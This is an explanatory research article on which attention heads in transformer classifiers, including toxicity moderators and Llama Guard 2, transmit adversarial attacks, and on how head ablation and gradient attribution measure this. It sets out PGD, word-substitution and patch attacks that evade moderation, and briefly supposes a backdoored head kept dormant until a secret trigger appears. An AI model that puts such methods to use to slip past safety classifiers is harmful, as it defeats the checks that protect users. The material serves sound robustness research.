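# Which attention heads in transformer classifiers are most vulnerable to adversarial attack: evidence from head ablation and gradient attribution

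## What is an attention head, and how are transformer classifiers attacked?

A transformer is a neural network that treats a text or an image as a series of pieces and repeatedly passes information between them through units called attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head sets how much every piece draws from every other piece. A transformer classifier is a transformer that answers one fixed question, such as whether a comment is toxic or what object a photograph shows. Small transformer classifiers are still used for content moderation because, as Roitman notes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), they are faster and cost less to run than large chat models.

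A slight change to the input can often make a transformer classifier give the wrong label. Researchers have two main tools for finding which attention heads transmit the effect of that change. Ablation means removing a head and measuring what changes. Gradient attribution uses derivatives to estimate a head's effect without removing it. Judging either tool requires knowing what a head computes and what an attacker does.

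### From a sentence to a label

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, a study of toxicity classifiers by Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), includes the example comment "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles". The models they studied include BERT, a Google text model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018).

BERT first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the base-sized model. The embedding is the sum of three vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks which sentence it belongs to when the input has two. At this point the vector for "imbeciles" contains no information about the words around it.

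Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which transforms every token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vectors. Each computes a contribution and adds it to what is already there. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), wrote the step as

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x)),$$

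where $x$ is the incoming vector, $\text{Sublayer}(x)$ is the contribution, and LayerNorm rescales the result. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, but a later head works on a sum to which all the earlier ones have contributed, so heads interact through the residual stream, as Kadem and Zheng point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

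After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the classification token. It multiplies this vector by a small matrix with one row per label to get a score for each label, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so the word "imbeciles" can affect the prediction only if heads have carried information from its position to the classification token, directly or through other tokens.

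BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. RoBERTa-base, a version of BERT with a revised training recipe, has the same layout, according to *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021). Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024. Unlike the other two, it is a text generator, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The first word it generates, "safe" or "unsafe", is its classification.

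Image classifiers such as ViT and DeiT follow the BERT pattern, but their tokens are squares cut from a picture, typically 16 by 16 pixels each. A 224 by 224 pixel picture becomes 196 tokens, and the model adds a class token that serves the same purpose as BERT's classification token.

### What one head computes

The whole of a head fits in one line:

$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

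An attention head starts from a table $X$ of the current token vectors, one row per token. Three learned matrices turn $X$ into three smaller tables: the queries $Q = XW_Q$, the keys $K = XW_K$ and the values $V = XW_V$. In BERT-base, each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ has $d = 64$ numbers, which is the token vector length of 768 divided by the 12 heads.

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $QK^{\top}$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key, a raw score for how much token $i$ will draw from token $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these scores from growing with the size of the head, since the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d$ if their components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total of its row, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1 in each row. Multiplying these weights by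 $V$ gives each token a weighted average of the values.

Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiply the result by one more learned matrix, $W^O$. This is the same as giving each head its own slice of $W^O$ and adding up the results. So the attention part of a BERT-base layer contributes a sum of 12 terms, one per head, and setting a head's output to zero deletes one term. (The rescaling afterwards means that the deletion also shifts everything else a little.)

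An attacker can reach a head's output by two routes, because $X$ enters the formula twice: once through the attention weights and once through the values. Write $A$ for the table of attention weights, so that the head is $A\,X\,W_V$. For a small change $\Delta X$ in the input to the head,

$$\Delta\,\text{head} \;\approx\; (\Delta A)\,X\,W_V \;+\; A\,(\Delta X)\,W_V .$$

The left-hand term is the weight route, in which the change alters where the head draws information from. The right-hand term is the value route, in which the head draws from the same places but passes on different information. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) derived this split from the product rule of calculus in *Give Me Your Attention*, a study of attacks on image transformers.

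Suppose, with invented numbers, that one component of the values measures evidence of an insult, and is 5 at "imbeciles" and 0 at every other token. If the classification token gives "imbeciles" a weight of 0.8, the head passes on 0.8 × 5 = 4. An attack on the values might lower the 5 to 1, so that the head passes on only 0.8. An attack on the weights might leave the 5 alone but shift attention to a harmless word, lowering the weight on "imbeciles" to 0.1, so that the head passes on only 0.5. Either way the classifier loses most of the evidence, but the attack on the weights leaves it intact in the values.

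Gradients do not measure the two routes equally well. When one attention weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, a state called softmax saturation, the gradient through the weights nearly vanishes.

### How an attacker changes the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a model misclassifies it even though the right answer has not changed. In the toxicity study, replacing "observations" with "terms" changed the model's classification of the comment above from toxic to non-toxic. The meaning shifts a little, but the comment is still plainly an insult.

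The substitution leaves "imbeciles" in place. In the first layer, the value at that position is also unchanged, but its attention weight may differ because the weights in each row sum to 1. From the second layer on, each vector contains information from other words, so the substitution can change both the value and the weight. We can't tell from this example alone which change caused the error. Substitutions can also cause the opposite error. Changing "USA" to "us" in a harmless complaint about the immigration system made a classifier call it toxic.

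An attacker can confine the change to a small patch of an image. Brown, Mané and colleagues made this idea well known in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). When they laid a printed sticker beside a banana, the classifier's answer changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Their classifier was an older convolutional network without attention heads, but transformers are vulnerable too. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 photographs, covering 0.5% of the image. The accuracy of ViT-B, a standard image transformer, fell from 85.0% to 13.5%. This was an ordinary attack on the model's final answer, but they also built patches aimed at the attention weights.

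The budget is the set of limits on how an attacker may change the input. In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in a small area to any colours. In a more traditional image attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but each only slightly. In a text attack, the attacker may swap words, as long as the result reads much like the original.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used only outputs. They hid each word in turn to see how far the correct label's score fell, then replaced the most influential words with alternatives proposed by a second copy of BERT. On film reviews, this cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4%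 of the words. An attacker can therefore greatly reduce accuracy without knowing anything about the model's heads, but choosing particular heads to attack requires access to the model's internals. White-box access is realistic for a model whose weights anyone can download, but closer to a worst case for a company's private moderation model.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

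$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct label and $x^t$ the input after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each input number to raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by the same step $\alpha$. If this takes the input outside the permitted set $x+\mathcal{S}$, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back in. For example, take a pixel of brightness 0.50, a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01. Three upward steps bring the pixel to 0.53, and the projection cancels a fourth.

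Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst permitted input by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. It ended at nearly the same loss every time, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This may not hold for transformers, because the tests used handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and because the gradients in attention are small.

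A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there is no word halfway between "observations" and "terms". Text versions of PGD therefore make small changes to the embeddings and then convert the result to real words. Furniturewala and Zubiaga took their attack from Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, whose method also penalises drift from the original meaning. In each of the toxicity study's ten rounds, the attack shifts the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, keeps the shift within the budget, and replaces the shifted points with the nearest valid tokens. A language model that predicts missing words helps to choose the substitutes.

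Snapping to the nearest real word can weaken the attack, because that word may be some way from the point reached by following the gradient, and the loss there may be lower than the gradient-based estimate. The only reliable test is to run the finished sentence through the classifier.

### Counting the damage

Two measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 comments right and an attack flips 60 of those 90. The success rate is 60/90, or 67%, and the robust accuracy is 30/100, or 30%. The two are linked:

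$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

By this formula the fall from 90.9% to 11.4% on film reviews corresponds to a success rate of about 87%.

Papers use different totals to calculate attack success rate, and the difference can be large. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report a success rate of 67.9% against a BERT model trained on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments. That is 5,026 of all 7,400 comments, including those the model already had wrong. They also report an accuracy under attack of 0.06%, which seems inconsistent with an attack that failed on nearly a third of the comments. They seem to have measured this accuracy only on the texts that fooled the model, since the adversarial texts they later split into halves of 2,513 also total 5,026. With a clean accuracy near 95%, robust accuracy in the usual sense would be roughly 27%. For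 RoBERTa on the same data, where the attack succeeded on 32.6% of comments, it would be about 62%.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed toxic comments. Only 583 of those 7,400 comments were originally toxic, so at least 4,443 of the 5,026 successful attacks on BERT were false alarms on harmless comments.

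## What does it mean to call an attention head vulnerable?

Attack success rate and robust accuracy describe a whole classifier, so the vulnerability of a single head has to be measured differently. Researchers have used the word in at least three senses. In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure a head's vulnerability by how far the model's output probability falls when they remove it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call a head vulnerable if removing it lowers the loss on text that has already fooled the classifier. Lovisotto and colleagues mean a head whose attention an attacker can redirect, and note that it is unclear in advance which head that will be.

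The names crucial, complicit and manipulable keep these properties apart. A head can have any one of them without the other two.

### The three quantities

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is removed. This number is now usually called a head mask. The loss on input $x$ is written $L(x)$ when every head is intact and $L(x;\,\xi_h=0)$ when head $h$ is removed.

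A head is **crucial** if removing it raises the loss on clean inputs:

$$\text{crucial}_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean } x}\big[L(x;\,\xi_h=0) - L(x)\big].$$

Calculating this score requires only labelled clean inputs and one extra pass over them per head. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used 10,000 comments. The score can be negative, because removing a head sometimes improves performance. Michel and colleagues removed heads individually from the encoder of a translation model and found that 8 of the 96 significantly changed translation quality. Removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations.

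A head is **complicit** if removing it lowers the loss on attacked inputs:

$$\text{complicit}_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked } x'}\big[L(x') - L(x';\,\xi_h=0)\big].$$

Measuring vulnerability this way requires running an attack first, and the score is specific to that attack. A different attack might work through different heads. The score also depends on which attacked inputs are used. Furniturewala and Zubiaga kept only those on which the attack had succeeded.

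A head is **manipulable** if an attacker can do a lot of damage through that head alone:

$$\text{manipulable}_h(x) = \max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}}\big[L\big(x;\,h \leftarrow h(x')\big) - L(x)\big].$$

The set $x+\mathcal{S}$ contains the inputs that the attacker's budget permits, as in PGD. The arrow means that the model runs on the clean input $x$, but with the output of head $h$ replaced by what the head produces on $x'$. The other heads start from the clean input, so any change in the loss must come through $h$.

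This kind of transplant comes from causal mediation analysis. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he", recorded a head's attention weights, and put those weights into a run on the original prompt. Then they measured how much this changed the relative odds of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They call the result the natural indirect effect. It covers only the effect through the weights, since they left the values alone, and only for one change chosen in advance. The manipulable score covers both weights and values and takes the worst of all permitted changes.

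That maximum makes manipulability by far the most demanding of the three to measure. Measuring it requires clean labelled inputs, a stated budget, white-box access and a separate search for every head and every input. Since a search can miss the worst case, its result is only a lower bound.

With all three scores, some of the top head's lead may be due to chance, because it is selected from 144 or 1,024 heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore calls for matched controls and for data not used to choose the head.

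### An example with three heads

The scores are easiest to compare when the prediction is a plain sum. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use an approximation of this kind in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the last rescaling step is treated as linear, each answer's score is the sum of one contribution per head and the contributions from the other components. The margin is the right answer's score minus the best wrong answer's score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

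Take an invented classifier whose margin is A + B + C − 1.0, where the letters are the contributions of three heads.

| Head | Clean contribution | Attacked contribution | Clean margin without the head | Attacked margin without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.3 | −4.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | −2.5 |
| C | 0.2 | −4.0 | 2.5 | +1.8 |
| All heads intact | | | 2.7 | −2.2 |

With two labels, the usual loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$. On the clean input, removing head A raises the loss from 0.07 to 0.85 and makes the prediction wrong, while removing head C has little effect. On the attacked input, removing C lowers the loss from 2.31 to 0.15 and restores the right answer, while removing A raises the loss further. Clean ablation therefore ranks A first and C last, and attacked ablation reverses that order.

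The attacked ranking can include heads that didn't transmit the attack, because the complicit score doesn't account for what a head did before the attack. Suppose the constant of −1.0 were a fourth head, D, that contributes −1.0 to the margin on every input. Removing D would raise the attacked margin from −2.2 to −1.2, so D would count as complicit even though the attack had no effect on it.

The opposite mistake, missing a head that transmitted the attack, is also possible. The head in the earlier example passed on 4 units of evidence for an insult, but only 0.5 after an attack shifted its attention to a harmless word. It transmitted the attack through this drop in evidence. The remaining 0.5 still supports the right label, though, so removing the head would lower the margin further, and the head would not count as complicit.

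Comparing each head's contribution under attack with its contribution in the clean run avoids both mistakes. C's contribution fell by 4.2, A's by 0.5 and B's by 0.2, accounting for the whole drop of 4.9 in the margin. Transplanting C's attacked output into the clean run lowers the margin to −1.5, so the classifier answers wrongly, while transplanting A's leaves the margin at 2.2.

In real models, the same head can be crucial to clean predictions and also contribute to errors under attack. García-Carrasco and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 complete three-letter acronyms, a task equivalent to classification with 26 labels. Head 10.10 (layer 10, head 10, counting from 0) was one of the three heads whose replacement hurt clean predictions most. They then used gradients to find third words that made the model pick the wrong letter. When the right letter was A, head 10.10 made the largest negative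 contribution of those three heads and consistently pushed the model towards Q. Furniturewala and Zubiaga likewise found that one head topped both rankings in each of their Jigsaw classifiers, but in Llama Guard 2 the two top tens shared no heads.

Heads in a real transformer interact, so their effects don't simply add up. When Vig and colleagues transplanted all of GPT-2's heads at once, the effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. This gives some support to adding up the heads' separate effects as an approximation, but the experiment changed only a single pronoun. An attack that pushes many heads far from their usual outputs could well produce stronger interactions.

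### Why ablation does not measure manipulability

If the budget in the three-head example lets an attacker push A as low as 2.5, C as low as −4.0 and B as low as −6.0, then B is the most manipulable head. Transplanting B's worst output into the clean run gives a margin of 2.7 − 6.5 = −3.8, below the −1.5 that C can cause. Yet neither ablation ranking puts B first, because removing B on the clean input lowers the margin by only 0.5, and removing it on the attacked input doesn't help.

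The attack in the table left B at 0.3, so it missed the model's biggest weakness. This can easily happen with PGD. If B's softmax is saturated, the gradient through it is close to zero even when B's attention could move. An attacked ranking covers only the weaknesses that the chosen attack found.

Ablation sets a head's output to one fixed value, whereas an attacker looks for the worst value within reach, so ablation can overstate or understate a head's vulnerability. Setting A to zero lowers the margin by 3.0, but an attacker can lower it by only 0.5 through A. For B, ablation lowers the margin by 0.5, but an attacker can lower it by 6.5. Using an average instead of zero has the same problem because an average is also a single value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, which is the opposite of what an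 attacker looks for.

Some measurements suggest how much more damage the worst replacement can do than a typical one. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested GPT-2 on sentences in which one person gives another an object and the model must name the recipient. They kept the components thought to do this task and replaced the output of the rest with output from another sentence. Across a million random pairs of sentences, the divergence from the intact model's predictions averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. These figures don't describe any single head, because many components were replaced at once. A deliberate search for damaging pairs might also find a larger divergence than random sampling did.

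More direct evidence comes from two chat models. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that removing up to 20 selected heads changed almost nothing, while redirecting attention in the layers containing such heads often changed the response.

An attack on a single head needs a number to push up. Lovisotto and colleagues propose

$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} B^{hl}_{j i^*},$$

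where $B^{hl}_{j i^*}$ is the raw score, before softmax, that token $j$ gives to the attacker's patch $i^*$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. Raising the average draws the head's attention towards the patch. This is only half of manipulability, though. An attacker might redirect a head completely and still not change the label, if nothing later in the network depends on that head.

The difference between a crucial head and a manipulable one closely resembles an older distinction between features of the input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, model a classifier as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, much like the sum of heads above. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is above zero, and robustly useful if

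$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is also above zero, where $\Delta(x)$ holds the permitted changes. Put a head's contribution in place of $f$, and clean ablation roughly measures the ordinary average, while manipulability concerns how far the worst case falls below it.

Ordinary training favours features that help a classifier predict the class, whether or not those features are robust. To show this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a standard classifier misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the class it predicted. The new training set looked mislabelled to people, but a fresh classifier trained on it still did well on normal test images, so the fragile features must have carried real information about the classes. A head that relies on such features would be both crucial to the classifier's predictions and open to manipulation.

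*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) replies that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights instead of using such features. Head C would fit that description, with 0.2 on the clean input and −4.0 under attack. Both papers are about features rather than heads, but by analogy they give a reason to expect both types of head.

### What the attacker can change

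How easily an attacker can manipulate a head depends on which changes the attacker's access permits. Most attackers can change only the input. In that case, a bad output from a head counts as a vulnerability only if some permitted input produces it.

Other experiments alter attention inside the running model. Liong and colleagues' method, HackAttend, leaves the text unchanged and blocks about 1% of the entries in a head's table of attention weights, or 2 of 225 for a 15-token sentence. In one example, blocking the link between "a" and "emotional" made BERT classify the negative film review "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" as positive.

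Liong and colleagues present this method as a way to understand models, not as a practical attack. That seems right, because anyone able to edit attention inside a deployed classifier could simply overwrite its answer. An attacker who can only change the input may be unable to cause the same damage, since there may be no sentence that produces the blocked pattern. But the method doesn't give an upper limit on what such an attacker can do, because changing the words also changes a head's values, and blocking entries in that head does not.

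An attacker may also **tamper with training**, by altering the data or the weights before anyone uses the model. This changes the heads, so scores from an untampered copy may no longer apply. The data alone can greatly affect robustness. When Ilyas and colleagues edited training images to keep only the features that a robust classifier relied on, ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with good accuracy under attack. The same edit based on a standard classifier gave almost no robustness.

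A saboteur could try to train a head to stay nearly idle until a secret trigger appears in the input. Clean ablation would rank this head near the bottom. Attacked ablation would expose it only if the test inputs happened to contain the trigger.

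## How does head ablation show what a head contributes?

To find a classifier's crucial heads by ablation, a researcher takes a clean test set and follows six steps:

1. Run the intact classifier on the test set and record its average loss as the baseline.
2. Replace one head's output with zeros, or with another stand-in value, and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. Run the same test set again.
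4. Subtract the baseline from the new average loss and record the difference as the head's score.
5. Put the head back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other head.
6. Rank the heads by score.

Step 4 can use accuracy instead of loss, but accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. In the three-head example, removing head B lowered the margin from 2.7 to 2.2, which raised the loss but left accuracy unchanged.

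Including the baseline, the procedure runs the test set 145 times for BERT-base and 1,025 times for Llama Guard 2. With 10,000 comments, that is 1.45 million and 10.25 million forward passes, respectively. Removing a head doesn't affect the layers before it, so saving and reusing their outputs avoids roughly half of the computation.

### What takes the head's place

A head's output on an input $x$ is the sum of its average output $\mu$ and its departure from that average:

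$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero ablation with mean ablation. Resampling, a third common method, replaces the head's output with its output on another input $x'$ chosen at random.

| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the head is switched off completely? |
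| Mean | $\mu$ | What happens if the head's output stops varying with the input? |
| Resampling | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | What happens if the head processes an unrelated input? |

The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a ranking of heads. Suppose a head always adds between 4.8 and 5.2 to the right answer's margin, with an average of 5.0. Zero ablation lowers the margin by about 5 and puts the head near the top of the ranking. Mean ablation lowers it by at most 0.2 and puts the head near the bottom. The classifier depends on the head's constant contribution but very little on the variation around it.

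The average also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation deletes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what they share. If a researcher averages a head's output over toxic comments alone, the average still contains evidence of toxicity, and replacing the head's output with it may change little. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method.

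Resampling gives the later layers a realistic output, but the result depends on which input that output came from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

Zero looks like a neutral value, but it often isn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They used pairs of statements that differ only in whether the right verdict is "true" or "false", and recorded a component's activation on each statement, $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. With $m$ as the midpoint of the two, a replacement value $v$ lands at

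$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a(x')-a(x)}.$$

On this scale, the clean value is +1, the other statement's value is −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, is 0. If a component has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4, and an activation of zero maps to 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2. Zeroing this component therefore supplies twice the normal signal for "false" rather than only erasing the evidence for "true".

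Setting a head's output to zero can also give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, because those layers were trained with the head's output always present in the residual stream. If a head always adds about 5 in some direction, a later layer may have learned to subtract 5. With the head at zero, the residual stream after that layer has a value of about −5 in that direction instead of about 0.

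LayerNorm spreads the disturbance further because it rescales the whole stream according to the stream's size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small text generator. Zeroing the head made LayerNorm amplify the rest of the stream on all of the tokens where the head contributed most. Mean ablation did so on 98.75% of these tokens and resampling on 90.66%. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's score even though that head had supported the token.

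A head that is irrelevant to the task can seem to matter under zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

An unfamiliar state can also activate parts of the network that are inactive on normal inputs. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in language models and kept them inactive on every benchmark prompt. Some interventions still produced the expected answer through these pathways, which the model never uses on ordinary text.

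### How many heads a model can lose

Two studies in 2019 found that trained transformers could lose many of their heads with little effect on performance. In one, Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a translation model. They also tested BERT-base on MultiNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, by removing all but the best head from one layer at a time. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

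The translation model's one exception was its last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence, a type of attention BERT doesn't have. Leaving only one head in that layer lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality out of 100, by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.05.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads from all layers together, starting with those with the lowest gradient-based scores. They could remove 40% of BERT's heads, about 58 of 144, with no noticeable drop in performance on MultiNLI, and up to 60% on SST-2, which involves labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads. Performance fell sharply when they removed more than this.

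Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed an even larger share of the heads from the encoder of an English–Russian translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, a version with 4 heads lost 0.25 BLEU.

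The two studies measured different things, because Voita and colleagues let the encoder's weights change as they removed heads. Some of the remaining heads took over lost functions. Heads that had drawn mainly from neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. Their result therefore shows how few heads the task requires after retraining. Michel and colleagues changed no weights, so their figures show how many heads an existing model can do without, which is closer to what matters for a classifier already in use.

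The heads that Voita and colleagues' method removed last had recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. Kadem and Zheng's review reports that the neighbouring-word heads were among the least important, but Voita and colleagues found the opposite. A later theoretical study, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), found that about one head per hidden feature was enough in a simplified model and the rest could be removed.

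BERT's performance drops sharply after 40% of its heads are removed, which is hard to reconcile with the view these results encouraged, that most heads hardly matter. If most heads contributed nothing, removing more of them would still not reduce performance.

### Why removing one head can understate it

Head ablation can understate a head's contribution because of redundancy and self-repair. If two heads supply the same evidence and the classifier needs only one copy, removing either head leaves the prediction unchanged. In self-repair, later components change their output after a head is removed and partly compensate for its absence.

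McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. In one example, removing layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer, a response they named the Hydra effect. Some feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

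Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, can't be the only reason models cope with missing parts. Some researchers had suspected it was the cause, but McGrath and colleagues saw the same behavior in a model trained without dropout. However, they removed entire layers, which left open whether models also cope with the loss of a single head.

Rushing and Nanda found that it does, in several families of language model. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the right token's score by itself, with the change in that score after ablation:

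$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and ablation has measured less than half of the head's direct contribution.

The amount that later components restored varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was almost nothing, and sometimes it was more than the head had supplied, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. LayerNorm alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure.

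Self-repair can also occur without a backup, when a later neuron cancels part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. When the head is ablated, the neuron does not subtract the 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for most apparent self-repair. They varied the signal in one or two important neurons by measured amounts and tracked 81 later components in four chat models. For 68 of these, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the signal. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of the 68 components, 52 were counterweights, meaning they opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened.

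LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. This gap is unsurprising, since replacing a whole head, as Rushing and Nanda did, probably changes the size of the residual stream more than adjusting one or two neurons does.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the idea that components oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. In five of seven families of language model, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues cite work on image transformers in which layers mostly reinforced one another. Self-repair may therefore be weaker in ViT than in Llama Guard 2, which Meta built on Llama 3, one of the five families.

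If counterweights are the main mechanism, they would offset part of an attacker's change to a head, just as they would offset part of an ablation. But the response levelled off when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal well beyond its normal range. A strong attack might therefore do more damage than the head's ablation score suggests.

Scores that understate what heads contribute can still rank them correctly. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error may leave the top heads in place. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a small example from transformers of two or three layers, where removing one head at a time changed behaviour in the same direction as removing all of them, but by less. Heads with close substitutes are at most risk of being misranked, and can fall to the bottom of the list.

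### Removing several heads at once

Joint ablation removes groups of heads, so that a substitute can't hide what a head does. Take two heads, either of which is enough for a score of 1:

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| intact | removed | 1 |
| removed | intact | 1 |
| removed | removed | 0 |

One-at-a-time ablation uses only the first three rows and gives both heads a score of zero. The fourth row shows that the model needs at least one of them.

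*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the smallest GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three heads that mainly copy the name lowers the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

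To find backups, Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of heads $S$, then measure how much each other head's ablation effect has grown:

$$\text{score}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ intact}.$$

This score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 50% for guessing. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every single-head measurement on the intact model, including gradients. However, the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. Removing the wrong three heads first lowered the figure to about 40%, even when their removal did similar damage.

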